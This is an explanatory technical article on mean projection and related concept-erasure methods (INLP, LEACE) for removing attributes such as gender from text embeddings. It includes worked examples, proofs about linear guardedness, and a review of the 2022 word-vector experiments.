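# Mean projection for removing information from neural representations, and its limits for text

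## Vectors, classifiers and the aim of removing a concept

Mean projection removes one labelled concept, such as a person's gender, from the vectors that a neural network computes for text. Researchers call this kind of technique concept erasure. Mean projection averages the vectors in each of two groups, such as biographies of women and biographies of men, and deletes the direction between the two averages from every vector. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* as a single, targeted projection to replace a method that deletes many directions in turn.

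### How a text becomes a vector

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a text embedding as a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text of any length. Researchers also call this list a representation. It marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A program can measure distances between these points, although it cannot directly measure distances between meanings.

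The simplest kind of representation gives each word one vector, the same wherever the word occurs. The best-known example, word2vec, learns its vectors from which words appear together. A widely used version trained on Google News has a 300-number vector for each of three million words and phrases. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. Differences between vectors also reflect relations between words, so "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". The weakness is that "grandfather" the relative and "grandfather" the verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, share a vector. A whole biography can be represented by the sum or average of its words' vectors.

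In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) made a word's vector depend on the words around it. They picked 15 percent of the word pieces in a text at random, hid most of those, and trained a network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. The smaller of their two main models has 12 layers and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word piece. Every text begins with a special marker, and classifiers commonly use the marker's final vector as a summary of the text.

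Without further training, BERT's output vectors are a poor summary of a sentence. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compared the similarity of sentence vectors with human judgements on seven datasets. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the vector for BERT's [CLS] marker scored 29 and the average of its word vectors scored 55, while the average of an older set of static word vectors scored 61. Their own sentence encoder also averages BERT's output vectors, but they first trained the network further on pairs of sentences with known relations, which raised the score to 75. Most text encoders since then have been trained in much the same way, by moving the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. Experiments on concept removal use all these kinds of vector, and a result on static word vectors may not hold for a sentence encoder.

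### Classifiers and probes

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of a vector x by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum is written w·x, where w is the vector of weights. It depends only on how far x extends in the direction of w, so the boundary between the two classes is flat. For more than two classes, the usual method is to compute one such score per class and choose the class with the highest score.

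A small multilayer network (a multilayer perceptron) computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, such as replacing negative values with zero, and then takes a weighted sum of the results. Its border between classes can therefore curve or fold. Suppose half of one class sits at −2 on a line and half at +2, while all of the other class sits at 0. Both classes have an average of 0, and no single threshold separates them, but a network that applies the nonlinear function to two weighted sums can.

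Researchers also use classifiers to measure what information representations contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a classifier trained on a model's representations to predict some property, while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe recovers grammatical tense from sentence vectors, then that sort of classifier can extract tense from them. Some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorising its training examples, and one check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. Linear probes tend to predict these labels poorly, as they should, while nonlinear probes often predict them well, so a high score from a nonlinear probe is harder to interpret. A low score is also ambiguous, since a stronger probe or more data might have raised it. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses the property in its own predictions.

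### Biographies, professions and gender

Much of the work on concept removal relies on the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, and half have at most 72 words and punctuation marks. The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, so the classifier gets only the rest. The gender label comes from the pronouns and is therefore binary, which the researchers acknowledge leaves some people out.

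Their example is an invented nurse, Nancy Lee. The classifier should predict "nurse" from a text saying that she graduated from Lehigh University and has experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. Her profession is the task label y, which the user still wants to predict, and her gender is the concept label z, which the user wants to remove.

Results for surgeons show why someone might want to remove gender information. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data. A classifier that used the words in each biography correctly identified 71 percent of the male surgeons and 54.5 percent of the female ones, a difference called the true-positive-rate gap. As a result, women made up only 11.6 percent of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession actually has.

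De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. The gaps shrank with little or no loss of accuracy, but they remained large for some occupations. New classifiers could still guess gender correctly from the scrubbed biographies 65.5 to 68.2 percent of the time, on a sample where blind guessing gives 50 percent. Words like "husband" and "mother" revealed gender, as did many weaker hints. The researchers concluded that deleting every word correlated with gender would not be feasible. Editing the vector instead is meant to deal with all the hints at once.

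### Deleting one direction

Picture a sheet of paper with an origin in the middle, an arrow w of length 1 starting there, and a point p somewhere on the sheet. The product p·w is the distance p reaches along the arrow. Subtract that much of the arrow from p and the point slides, parallel to w, until it hits the line that passes through the origin at right angles to the arrow. This is projection along w, and its formula is

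p′ = p − (p·w)w.

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and p = (4, 2), the product p·w is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4. Subtracting 4w = (2.4, 3.2) from p leaves p′ = (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along w. The point (5.8, 4.4), three units further along w, also ends up at p′, so no later step can recover the difference between the two points from the result.

In 768 dimensions, the sheet becomes a space and the line becomes a flat subspace of 767 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The edit moves p to p′, the nearest point in that subspace, so no smaller change would reach it. It usually alters all 768 numbers a little, because w rarely lines up with a single coordinate. After the edit, a classifier with weights along w gives every text the same score. Classifiers with other weights may still detect the concept, so how well the edit removes it depends on the choice of w.

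### Three purposes, three standards

Fairness is the most familiar purpose. For example, a program that screens applicants should not use their gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) aimed for obliviousness, meaning that the network does not base its decision on gender. The last layer of a typical classification network is linear, so it cannot use gender if no linear classifier can find gender in the vectors that enter it. The researchers noted that obliviousness is not the same as equal treatment on the usual fairness measures, although the two tended to go together in their experiments. When the purpose is fairness, users normally retrain the last layer after the edit, and the new layer can adapt to some distortion. Privacy is a stricter aim, because someone who receives the edited vectors can train any classifier on them, including a nonlinear one.

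One aim of removing a concept is *interpretation*. Probes can show that a model's internal vectors contain information, but not whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if a model uses parts of speech to predict words, deleting that information from its vectors should make its predictions worse. This inference requires the deletion to leave the rest of the model intact, because other damage could also lower accuracy. They therefore compared the results with those from deleting random directions, equal in number to the directions deleted for parts of speech.

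*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' predictions, applies erasure only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. On this view, erasing gender or occupation is ill-defined, because each changes from one value to another and has no "absent" value. This objection to erasure seems strong for interpretation, since nobody can say what a model should predict for a biography with no gender. It is weaker for fairness, where the edit only has to remove the gender information that the classifier could use.

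One aim of removing a concept is *cleaning data* for statistical analysis, which has little to do with protected groups. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) describe a political scientist who clusters the vectors of senators' tweets and congressional bill summaries to find topics. Many of the clusters are mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries. After Fan and colleagues erased information about the source from the vectors, the clusters mixed the two and still grouped texts by subject. In a multilingual document search, erasing information about language raised the share of queries whose top result was the right document from 0.18 to 0.83. They used LEACE, a method related to mean projection that changes the vectors as little as possible on average.

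Complete removal may not be necessary for this last purpose. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) compared erasure based on true source labels with erasure based on automatically found clusters, using US Supreme Court case summaries from three sources. The cluster-based version left the source easier to recover (0.699 against 0.615, where 0.5 is chance), but the right document appeared among the top ten search results almost as often (0.787 against 0.800). An analyst could accept the remaining source information, but someone protecting a sensitive attribute could not.

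### Two demands in tension

All three purposes require removing the concept while keeping everything else. These goals conflict when the concept is correlated with something worth keeping. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of screening CVs, where removing gender can hurt the prediction of profession because some professions are strongly gendered.

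In a dataset of nurses and surgeons where 80 percent of the women but only 30 percent of the men are nurses, the women's average vector would lie closer to the nurses' average and the men's closer to the surgeons', even if gender itself had no effect on the vectors. The difference between the women's and men's averages therefore points partly from surgeon to nurse, and removing that direction also removes some of the information that distinguishes the professions.

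*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when gender and profession are correlated, any edit that equalises the overall averages for women and men must either wipe out the linear signal for profession or leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession. For example, suppose 80% of the women and 30% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. If an edit gives female and male nurses the same average vector n, and female and male surgeons the same average vector s, the women's overall average is 0.8n + 0.2s and the men's is 0.3n + 0.7s, a difference of 0.5(n − s). These averages are equal only if n equals s, and in that case a linear classifier can't predict profession at all. The paper's experiments used images and LEACE, but the proof requires only equal averages, which mean projection also produces.

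### History of the linear approach

The modern line of work begins with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016). They found that the word2vec arithmetic that completes "man is to king as woman is to queen" also pairs "computer programmer" with "homemaker". They automatically generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to rate them. For 29 of the analogies, at least half of the raters saw a stereotype. To locate gender, they computed the differences between the vectors in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and extracted the one direction that best summarised them. For words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of the vector along this direction and rescaled the remainder to length 1. A further step placed each neutral word at equal distances from both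 members of a pair like "grandmother" and "grandfather". Their stated aims were to reduce the bias and to keep the embedding useful, including legitimate links such as the one between "man" and "father".

In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that such edits mostly hid the bias, which could still be recovered from the rest of the vector. Part of the problem was the use of hand-picked word pairs. After Ravfogel and colleagues deleted ten directions taken from such pairs, a linear classifier could still sort words by their original gender bias with 80.7 percent accuracy. Their own method, INLP, learns directions from labelled data by repeatedly training a classifier and deleting the direction it uses. Deleting ten directions found this way reduced the accuracy to 54.4 percent.

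After INLP, researchers looked for fewer and better-chosen directions to remove. Mean projection appeared in 2022 and LEACE in 2023. Another method, SAL, deletes the directions that vary most closely with the concept, and is equivalent to mean projection when the concept has two values. All three methods achieve linear guardedness, which means roughly that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited vectors better than a constant guess. Holstege and colleagues then added a constraint that preserves the linear relation between the vectors and the task label.

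*MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's direction from a generative model's internal vectors, which is one way of steering the model, is a special case of LEACE when the vectors are standardised. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes removal that also holds against nonlinear classifiers as still largely an open problem. In a preparatory stage, *MANCE* (2026) applies LEACE and then also deletes the two directions along which the spread of the two classes differs most, because a nonlinear probe can exploit a difference in spread even where the averages agree.

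## How mean projection is computed and how it was first tested

Deleting a direction takes one subtraction per vector, so the hard part is choosing the direction. Mean projection computes it from two averages, whereas INLP, the method that Haghighatkhah and colleagues wanted to replace, gets it from a trained classifier.

### INLP step by step

INLP starts with a set of vectors and a concept label for each one. In each round, it trains a linear classifier to predict the label, then removes the direction of the classifier's weight vector w from all the vectors. A classifier with different weights may still be able to predict the label, so the next round repeats this on the edited vectors. INLP stops when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label, or after a number of rounds set by the user in advance.

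For a concept with two values, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones if training starts from zero weights and uses gradient descent on a convex loss. Each training step adds a multiple of some edited vector to the weights. The edited vectors have no component along the deleted directions, so neither do the weights. Ten rounds therefore delete ten separate dimensions.

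They also proved a limit on the damage from a single round. Deleting w changes the distance between two points by no more than the difference between their components along w, so two words that are equally "male" on that direction stay exactly as far apart. The proof assumes only that w has length 1, so the limit also holds for mean projection. INLP changes the distances again in every round.

### The mean projection algorithm

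Call the two classes plus and minus. Mean projection has four steps:

1. Average the vectors in each class to get μ₊ and μ₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other: δ = μ₊ − μ₋.
3. Divide δ by its own length to get a direction w of length 1.
4. Replace every vector p with p − (p·w)w.

Only the first step needs labels. Once w is known, step 4 works on any new text, even if its label is unknown. The two averages differed only along w, so the edit makes them equal.

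Four points in the plane are enough to check this by hand. Let the plus class contain (2, 1) and (0, −1), and the minus class (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), their difference is (2, 0), and w is (1, 0). The product p·w is the first coordinate of p, so the edit sets that coordinate to zero. Both classes then consist of the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no classifier can tell them apart. Mean projection usually removes less than this, because it only guarantees that the class averages match.

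On the same four points, INLP with a support vector machine (SVM) as its classifier also removes the second coordinate, which carries no information about the class by itself and which mean projection preserves. An SVM is a linear classifier that places its border in the middle of the widest possible gap between the classes. The plus points lie on the line y = x − 1 and the minus points on the parallel line y = x + 1. The widest gap runs between these lines, so the weight vector points along (1, −1). Deleting that direction preserves only the sum x + y, which is 3 and −1 for the plus points and 1 and −3 for the minus points. A threshold at 2 still sorts three of the four points correctly, so INLP needs another round, which deletes the remaining direction and moves all four points to the origin.

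The SVM tilted its weights because both coordinates contain the same noise, and subtracting the second from the first cancels it. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved a general version of this for INLP with least-squares classifiers. Their points have the form (s + an, n), where the sign of s sets the class, n is independent noise and a is a fixed number. The four points above are the case a = 1, with s and n each equal to 1 or −1. INLP stops after one round when a is 0, but for any other value it takes two rounds and deletes the whole plane. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate whatever a is, and deleting that coordinate leaves only noise.

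Changing a is a reversible change of coordinates, so it neither adds nor destroys information. Jin and colleagues conclude that the number of INLP rounds does not measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. The number of rounds therefore can't establish Ravfogel and colleagues' earlier claim that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word vectors.

### Boundary points and averages

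An SVM's direction also depends on fewer points. When a flat border can separate the classes, only the points nearest the border affect its position. When the classes overlap, points near the border or on the wrong side of it matter, but points well inside their own side still don't.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two datasets whose classes have the same outlines. In one, the points fill each outline evenly, and deleting the SVM's direction mixes the classes well. In the other, the points are bunched up. The SVM finds the same direction, but after it is deleted, a new classifier can still separate most of the points. The mean difference gives every point equal weight, so the bunching would shift it.

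INLP's first direction can be close to that of mean projection or far from it, depending on how strongly the SVM penalizes large weights. Users often leave this setting at its default. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, proved that in many cases an SVM amounts to a cropped version of the mean-difference classifier. If the penalty is strong enough, every point counts equally, and with classes of equal size the SVM's direction is exactly the mean difference.

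Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, warn that because every point has equal weight, a few extreme vectors can pull a class average away from most of its class. The edit then misses part of the concept and distorts something else. They suggest finding and removing outliers before averaging.

Small samples cause a similar error even without outliers. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors of 1,024 independent coordinates in which only the first determined the label. They estimated the mean difference from one sample, trained a new classifier on a separate edited sample and tested it on a third. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.881 when the averages came from 100 examples and 0.572 when they came from 8,000. With 100 examples, or 50 per class, the sampling errors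 in the 1,023 irrelevant coordinates add up to a vector about four times as long as the true difference, so mean projection mostly removes noise.

Testing a mean projection on the examples used to compute the averages would miss this problem. The projection makes the two class means match exactly on those examples, so a linear classifier trained on them gains nothing from the representations. Checking the projection therefore requires training and testing the probe on other texts.

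### The Tukey median variant

Outliers affect a median less than a mean. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, while the median is 3. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore proposed a variant of mean projection that replaces each class average with a Tukey median, which extends the median to many dimensions.

A Tukey median is a point with the greatest *depth*. A point's depth is the smallest number of data points that a flat cut through it can leave on one side, including those on the cut. For the five numbers, 22 has depth 1, because only 100 lies above it, and 3 has depth 3. Tukey median projection computes a Tukey median for each class and deletes the direction between them.

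After this variant of the projection, every linear classifier makes at least as many errors as the smaller of the two class medians' depths. The projection puts both medians at the same point. If a classifier's boundary moves, without turning, until it passes through that point, the number of errors in each class is at least the depth of that class's median. Moving the boundary back can correct the errors in one class but not in both.

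A set of n points in d dimensions always has a Tukey median with depth at least n/(d + 1). If the smaller class has m points, the classifier makes at least m/(d + 1) errors. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also constructed data on which no single projection can guarantee more than about m/d errors, so in the worst case no single projection can do much better than one based on the Tukey median.

However, the guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For two classes of 7,500 words in 300 dimensions, it ensures only 25 errors out of 15,000, so a classifier could still be 99.8 percent accurate. Exact Tukey medians also take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions. Fast approximations guarantee a depth only on the order of n/d², which is less than one point here. The researchers ran no experiments with the variant and recommend mean projection in practice, although it has no comparable guarantee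 and can fail on certain skewed datasets.

### More than two classes

For a concept with more than two values, Haghighatkhah and colleagues use k − 1 differences between class averages, where k is the number of classes. With female, male and neutral words, they subtract the female and male averages separately from the neutral average, then delete both resulting directions.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues instead subtract the average of all the other classes from each class average, which gives k differences. One of these is redundant, because each is a multiple of the difference between one class average and the overall average, and a suitably weighted sum of those differences is zero. In exact arithmetic, the two methods span the same k − 1 dimensions and remove the same information.

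The differences are rarely at right angles to each other, so deleting them one at a time gives the wrong answer. For example, if u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), deleting u from the point (0, 1, 5) changes nothing, since the point has no component along u. Deleting v then moves the point to (−0.48, 0.36, 5), giving it a component along u, which the first deletion was supposed to remove.

The remedy is to delete the whole plane that u and v span. Subtracting from v its part along u leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which is then rescaled to (0, 1, 0). This new direction is perpendicular to u, so deleting both gives (0, 0, 5) in either order. In matrix form, the edit multiplies each vector by I − QQᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of Q are the perpendicular directions. INLP needs a similar correction with more than two classes, and Ravfogel and colleagues recompute the joint projection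 after every round.

The number of deleted directions grows much faster with INLP than with mean projection. To remove information about 12 coarse parts of speech from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues deleted 12 directions with mean projection and 240 with INLP.

### The overall mean, and two close relatives

Plain mean projection sets the component along w to zero, wherever the data happen to lie. Suppose that the four points were all five units further to the right, with class averages at (6, 0) and (4, 0). The edit would still move every point to a first coordinate of 0, far from where any of them had been. A variant restores the overall mean μ by using

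p′ = p − ((p − μ)·w)w,

which sets the first coordinate to 5 instead. LEACE centres its edit on the overall mean in the same way, as the formula in *What Should Visual Place Recognition Be Invariant To?* (2026) shows.

The two versions remove the same information because they differ by a constant shift. A classifier trained on the edited vectors can offset the shift by adjusting its threshold. A classifier trained before the edit and then frozen has a fixed threshold, so the plain version may push all its scores in one direction. The shift also changes similarity measures based on the angle between vectors.

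The use of averages is older than the name "mean projection". Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, averaged the vectors of ten common female names and of ten common male names, and used the normalised difference as a gender direction. Removing this direction from every word vector is mean projection with 20 labelled examples. They also described a version that adds back a constant component. Their direction was similar to one computed from word pairs such as "he" and "she", with a dot product of 0.809 between the two unit vectors (1 would mean they were identical).

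Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) independently developed a closely related method in *Probing Word Syntactic Representations in the Brain by a Feature Elimination Method*. To find which brain regions respond to grammatical features, they compared how well word vectors with and without a feature predicted the brain scans of 19 people listening to stories. They remove a feature by deleting all the directions spanned by the class averages, rather than by the differences between them. This usually removes one extra dimension, because it also deletes whatever the averages have in common. The two methods agree on the original four points, since the averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on one line through the origin, and they also agree on the shifted points. But if the shift were five units upwards, the averages would be (1, 5) and (−1, 5), and Zhang and colleagues' method would delete the whole plane.

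Even with this extra loss, mean projection did much less damage than INLP in their tests. A linear classifier identified parts of speech from BERT's vectors with 97.9 percent accuracy before the edit, 21.8 percent after mean projection and 16.6 percent after INLP. Always guessing the most common class gives 11.8 percent. INLP removed slightly more of the target information, but it also cut accuracy for named entities, such as people and organisations, from 78.9 to 48.0 percent, while mean projection cut it to 77.5 percent.

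### The 2022 word-vector experiments

To test mean projection, Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues. Both groups used the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, a set of static word vectors with 300 numbers each. Ravfogel and colleagues subtracted the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" and labelled the 7,500 words furthest in that direction as male and the 7,500 furthest in the opposite direction as female. They added 7,500 neutral words with only a small component in that direction. The limit for "small" is 0.03 in the 2020 paper and 0.3 in the 2022 paper, although the 2022 paper reports using the same words.

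This design suits any method that deletes directions. The male and female labels are based on each word's position along a single line, so a linear classifier could separate the words perfectly before the edit. Gender labels for biographies come from the pronouns rather than from the vector, so they may not correspond as closely to a single direction.

One application of mean projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the three classes from 100 percent to about 34 percent, where chance is 33. INLP reached 39.9 percent after 6 rounds and 34.9 percent after 12. Mean projection deleted two directions in this test, while each round of INLP can delete up to three. With only male and female words, mean projection reduced accuracy to 50.6 percent by deleting one direction. INLP took 14 rounds to match that, so most of what it deleted was unnecessary for this task.

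The researchers next looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words. Mean projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, and INLP changed 43 after its full 35 rounds. Many of INLP's changes were harmless. For example, the neighbours of "seaside" went from "beach", "beachside" and "picturesque" to "beachside", "idyllic" and "seafront".

The neighbours of given names changed more, as they should when gender is removed. Mean projection changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. The nearest neighbours of "john" were originally "james", "william" and "paul". After mean projection, "mary" replaced "paul", as hoped. After INLP, the three were "deere", "scatman" and "betjeman", which appear with "john" in famous names but are not similar first names. Mean projection also had some odd effects, such as "olivia" losing "emma", "rachel" and "kate" and gaining "wilde", "munn" and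 "oliver".

### The random-projection test

One result seemed to favour INLP. SimLex-999 is a list of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the test measures how well the vectors' ranking of the pairs agrees with the human ranking. INLP raised the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489, while mean projection barely changed it. The 2022 paper reports mean projection's score as 0.385 in the text and appendix but 0.373 in its summary table. The second figure is identical to the score of the unedited vectors, so it is probably a copying error.

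| Measure | Unedited | Mean projection | INLP, 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.385 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.589 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.728 |
| WEAT, career and family | 0.738 | 0.173 | 0.008 |
| WEAT, maths and art | 0.584 | 0.191 | 0.084 |
| WEAT, science and art | 0.467 | 0.110 | −0.310 |

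Ravfogel and colleagues had suggested that gender distorts the similarities between word vectors in ways that people ignore, so removing it brings the vectors closer to human judgement. If so, INLP's extra rounds might be removing subtle traces of gender that mean projection misses. There was already reason to doubt this explanation, because only 62 of the 999 pairs contain a word with an explicitly gendered meaning, and most of INLP's gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could detect little remaining gender information.

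Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested the idea by deleting random directions, which have no particular connection to gender. They ran three procedures 500 times each. Deleting 35 random directions from the original vectors raised the average SimLex score to 0.447. Mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave 0.478, and eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random deletions gave 0.486. The full INLP score of 0.489 lies within the 95 percent range of both mixed procedures.

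Random deletion alone accounts for nearly two thirds of INLP's gain, and adding one mean projection brings this to about nine tenths. Removing gender seems to help a little, but most of the improvement comes from losing dimensions. However, the researchers weighted the random directions towards those in which the word vectors vary most, so the test doesn't show that deleting an arbitrary 35 dimensions would improve the score.

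The finding matters most when interpreting results, where the effects of losing dimensions can be mistaken for the effects of losing the concept. In the SimLex gain, the effect of losing dimensions happened to look like an improvement.

### Bias scores

INLP also did better on two of three bias tests. These come from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words, as *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) explains. Here the targets were, for example, career words and family words, and the attributes were male and female names. For each target word t, the test computes

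s(t) = (average similarity of t to the male names) − (average similarity of t to the female names),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score then compares s for the career words with s for the family words. Zero means that neither set leans further towards male names than the other does.

Mean projection reduced all three scores by 66 to 76 percent, more than the first round of INLP did. After 35 rounds, INLP had almost eliminated the career score and reduced the maths score further. On the science test, it reversed the bias and left a score of −0.310, larger in magnitude than the 0.110 left by mean projection. Ravfogel and colleagues had reported only significance levels, which did not show the reversal.

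INLP's scores fell to about the level of mean projection within two to four rounds, rose again, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. If INLP were gradually removing the last traces of gender, its scores should have improved steadily. On average, mean projection followed by 34 random deletions gave about the same career score as INLP, a slightly worse maths score, and a science score near zero. Random deletions alone mostly made the scores slightly worse, so the initial mean projection matters.

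Small differences between WEAT scores mean little. Each set contains only about eight words, and Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues showed in 2019 that changing the attribute words can produce statistically significant results in opposite directions. They used a simplified setting with one attribute word at a time, but their result is still a reason for caution about a gap as small as 0.191 versus 0.084. The fall from 0.738 to 0.173 is harder to dismiss, especially as the other two tests show falls of similar size.

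A broader check found much more remaining bias. It measured how strongly the 100 nearest neighbours of a profession word reflected that profession's original gender bias. The score was 85.2 percent for the unedited vectors, 74.5 percent after mean projection and 73.4 percent after INLP, so words with the same stereotype still clustered together. After mean projection, a small nonlinear network could still sort male from female words with 81.6 percent accuracy.

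## What equal class means guarantee against linear classifiers

Mean projection only makes the averages of two classes equal, yet after one projection a linear classifier could barely beat chance at sorting male from female words. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than a constant prediction. Because the theorem concerns loss rather than accuracy, a classifier that does no better than a constant prediction by this measure can still be right 90 percent of the time.

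### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor gives each vector x a score, s = w·x + b. Logistic regression turns this score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the text belongs to the plus class. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A score of 0 means a probability of one half and a loss of 0.693 whichever class is correct. A score of 2 means a loss of 0.127 if the text is in the plus class and 2.127 if it is not.

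This loss is convex, so the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. This is Jensen's inequality, and it holds for any convex loss. For example, if two plus texts have scores of 2 and −2, their losses average 1.127, while the loss at their average score of 0 is 0.693.

A constant guess gives every text the same score, so its lowest possible average loss depends only on the class sizes. With equal classes, the lowest logistic loss is 0.693. If 80 percent of the texts are in the plus class, the best constant probability is 0.8 and the loss is 0.500.

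Vectors *linearly guard* a concept if, for every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Belrose and colleagues instead define these as vectors that are among the worst possible for predicting the concept. The two definitions are equivalent because a linear predictor can always make a constant guess, and can do nothing else when all the vectors are identical.

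### Three equivalent conditions

Suppose that a concept has two values and both occur in the data. The following conditions are then equivalent:

- The two classes have the same average vector.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with the concept label.
- The vectors linearly guard the concept.

Let z be 1 for the plus class and 0 for the minus class, and let p be the share of texts in the plus class. The covariance of x and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or pμ₊ − pμ, where μ is the overall average. Since μ = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, the covariance equals p(1 − p)δ, where δ is the mean difference. It is zero only when δ is zero.

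**From equal averages to guardedness.** By Jensen's inequality, any linear predictor's average loss on the plus class is at least its loss at the average score for that class, w·μ₊ + b. The same bound holds for the minus class, where the average score is w·μ₋ + b. If the class averages are equal, both average scores equal the same number, c, so the predictor's overall loss is at least that of a constant guess that gives every text the score c.

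**From guardedness to equal averages.** If the class averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess under logistic loss. The constant guess has w = 0 and gives every text probability p. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − z)x for a single text, and the average slope is pμ − pμ₊ = −p(1 − p)δ. Because the averages differ, δ is not zero, so a small step of w in the direction of δ lowers the loss.

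Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for any number of classes. The result explains why mean projection needs to remove only one direction for a two-valued concept, however many rounds INLP takes, and supplies a proof that the original paper on mean projection lacked.

Equal class means are also equivalent to a fairness condition, that every linear score has the same average in both classes, including scores for other tasks. A linear "nurse" score, for example, would have the same average for women and men. But if an employer shortlists everyone above a threshold, the two groups could still pass at different rates.

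### Equal averages and high accuracy

Haghighatkhah and colleagues defined linear guarding in terms of accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier do significantly better than always choosing the larger class. Mean projection does not guarantee this.

Suppose class A has nine points at 1 and one at −9, while class B has nine points at −1 and one at 9. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the points linearly guard the class. Yet the rule "above 0 is A, below 0 is B" classifies 18 of the 20 points correctly.

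Logistic regression cannot use this rule to lower its average loss, because the loss also depends on how wrong each score is. With a weight of 0.1, the loss on each of the 18 correct points falls from 0.693 to 0.644, but the loss on each outlier rises to 1.241. The average is 0.704, which is worse than the 0.693 from guessing. With a weight of 1, the average is 1.182. Training therefore sets the weight to 0, and the classifier guesses.

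However, if the outlier in class A moves from −9 to −8, the average of A becomes 0.1 and the best weight becomes slightly positive. The loss falls by less than 0.001, but accuracy rises from 50 to 90 percent. So a tiny difference between the averages, such as sampling error would produce on new texts, can greatly change a probe's accuracy.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give a related example in which two classes are equally large and a classifier always gives the correct class a probability of 0.51. The classifier is never wrong, but its loss is 0.673, only 0.02 below that of a constant guess. If the class means are exactly equal, a linear classifier can't be perfectly accurate, because every point in one class would have to score higher than every point in the other, and the mean scores would then differ. Any lower accuracy is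 possible. For example, if one class has 99 points at 1 and one at −99, and the other has 99 points at −1 and one at 99, both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 99 percent of the points correctly.

They therefore also define guardedness by accuracy, which does limit differences in decisions. If the groups are equally large and no linear classifier identifies the group with more than 50 + ε percent accuracy, then the groups' shares of positive decisions from any two-way linear classifier differ by at most 2ε percentage points. In the skewed example, a threshold at 0 selects nine of the ten members of A and one of the ten members of B, although the two groups' average scores are equal.

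Ranking-based measures can also detect class differences that the loss does not reflect. He et al. point out that when class averages are equal, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. In the skewed example, this probability is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for chance.

The example shows the sensitivity to outliers that the Tukey median was meant to address. One outlier in each class cancels the other nine points in the average, so the class means are equal and mean projection deletes nothing. The class medians are 1 and −1, and deleting the direction between them moves all 20 points to 0, where every classifier makes ten errors. The theorem for the median method guarantees at least nine errors here.

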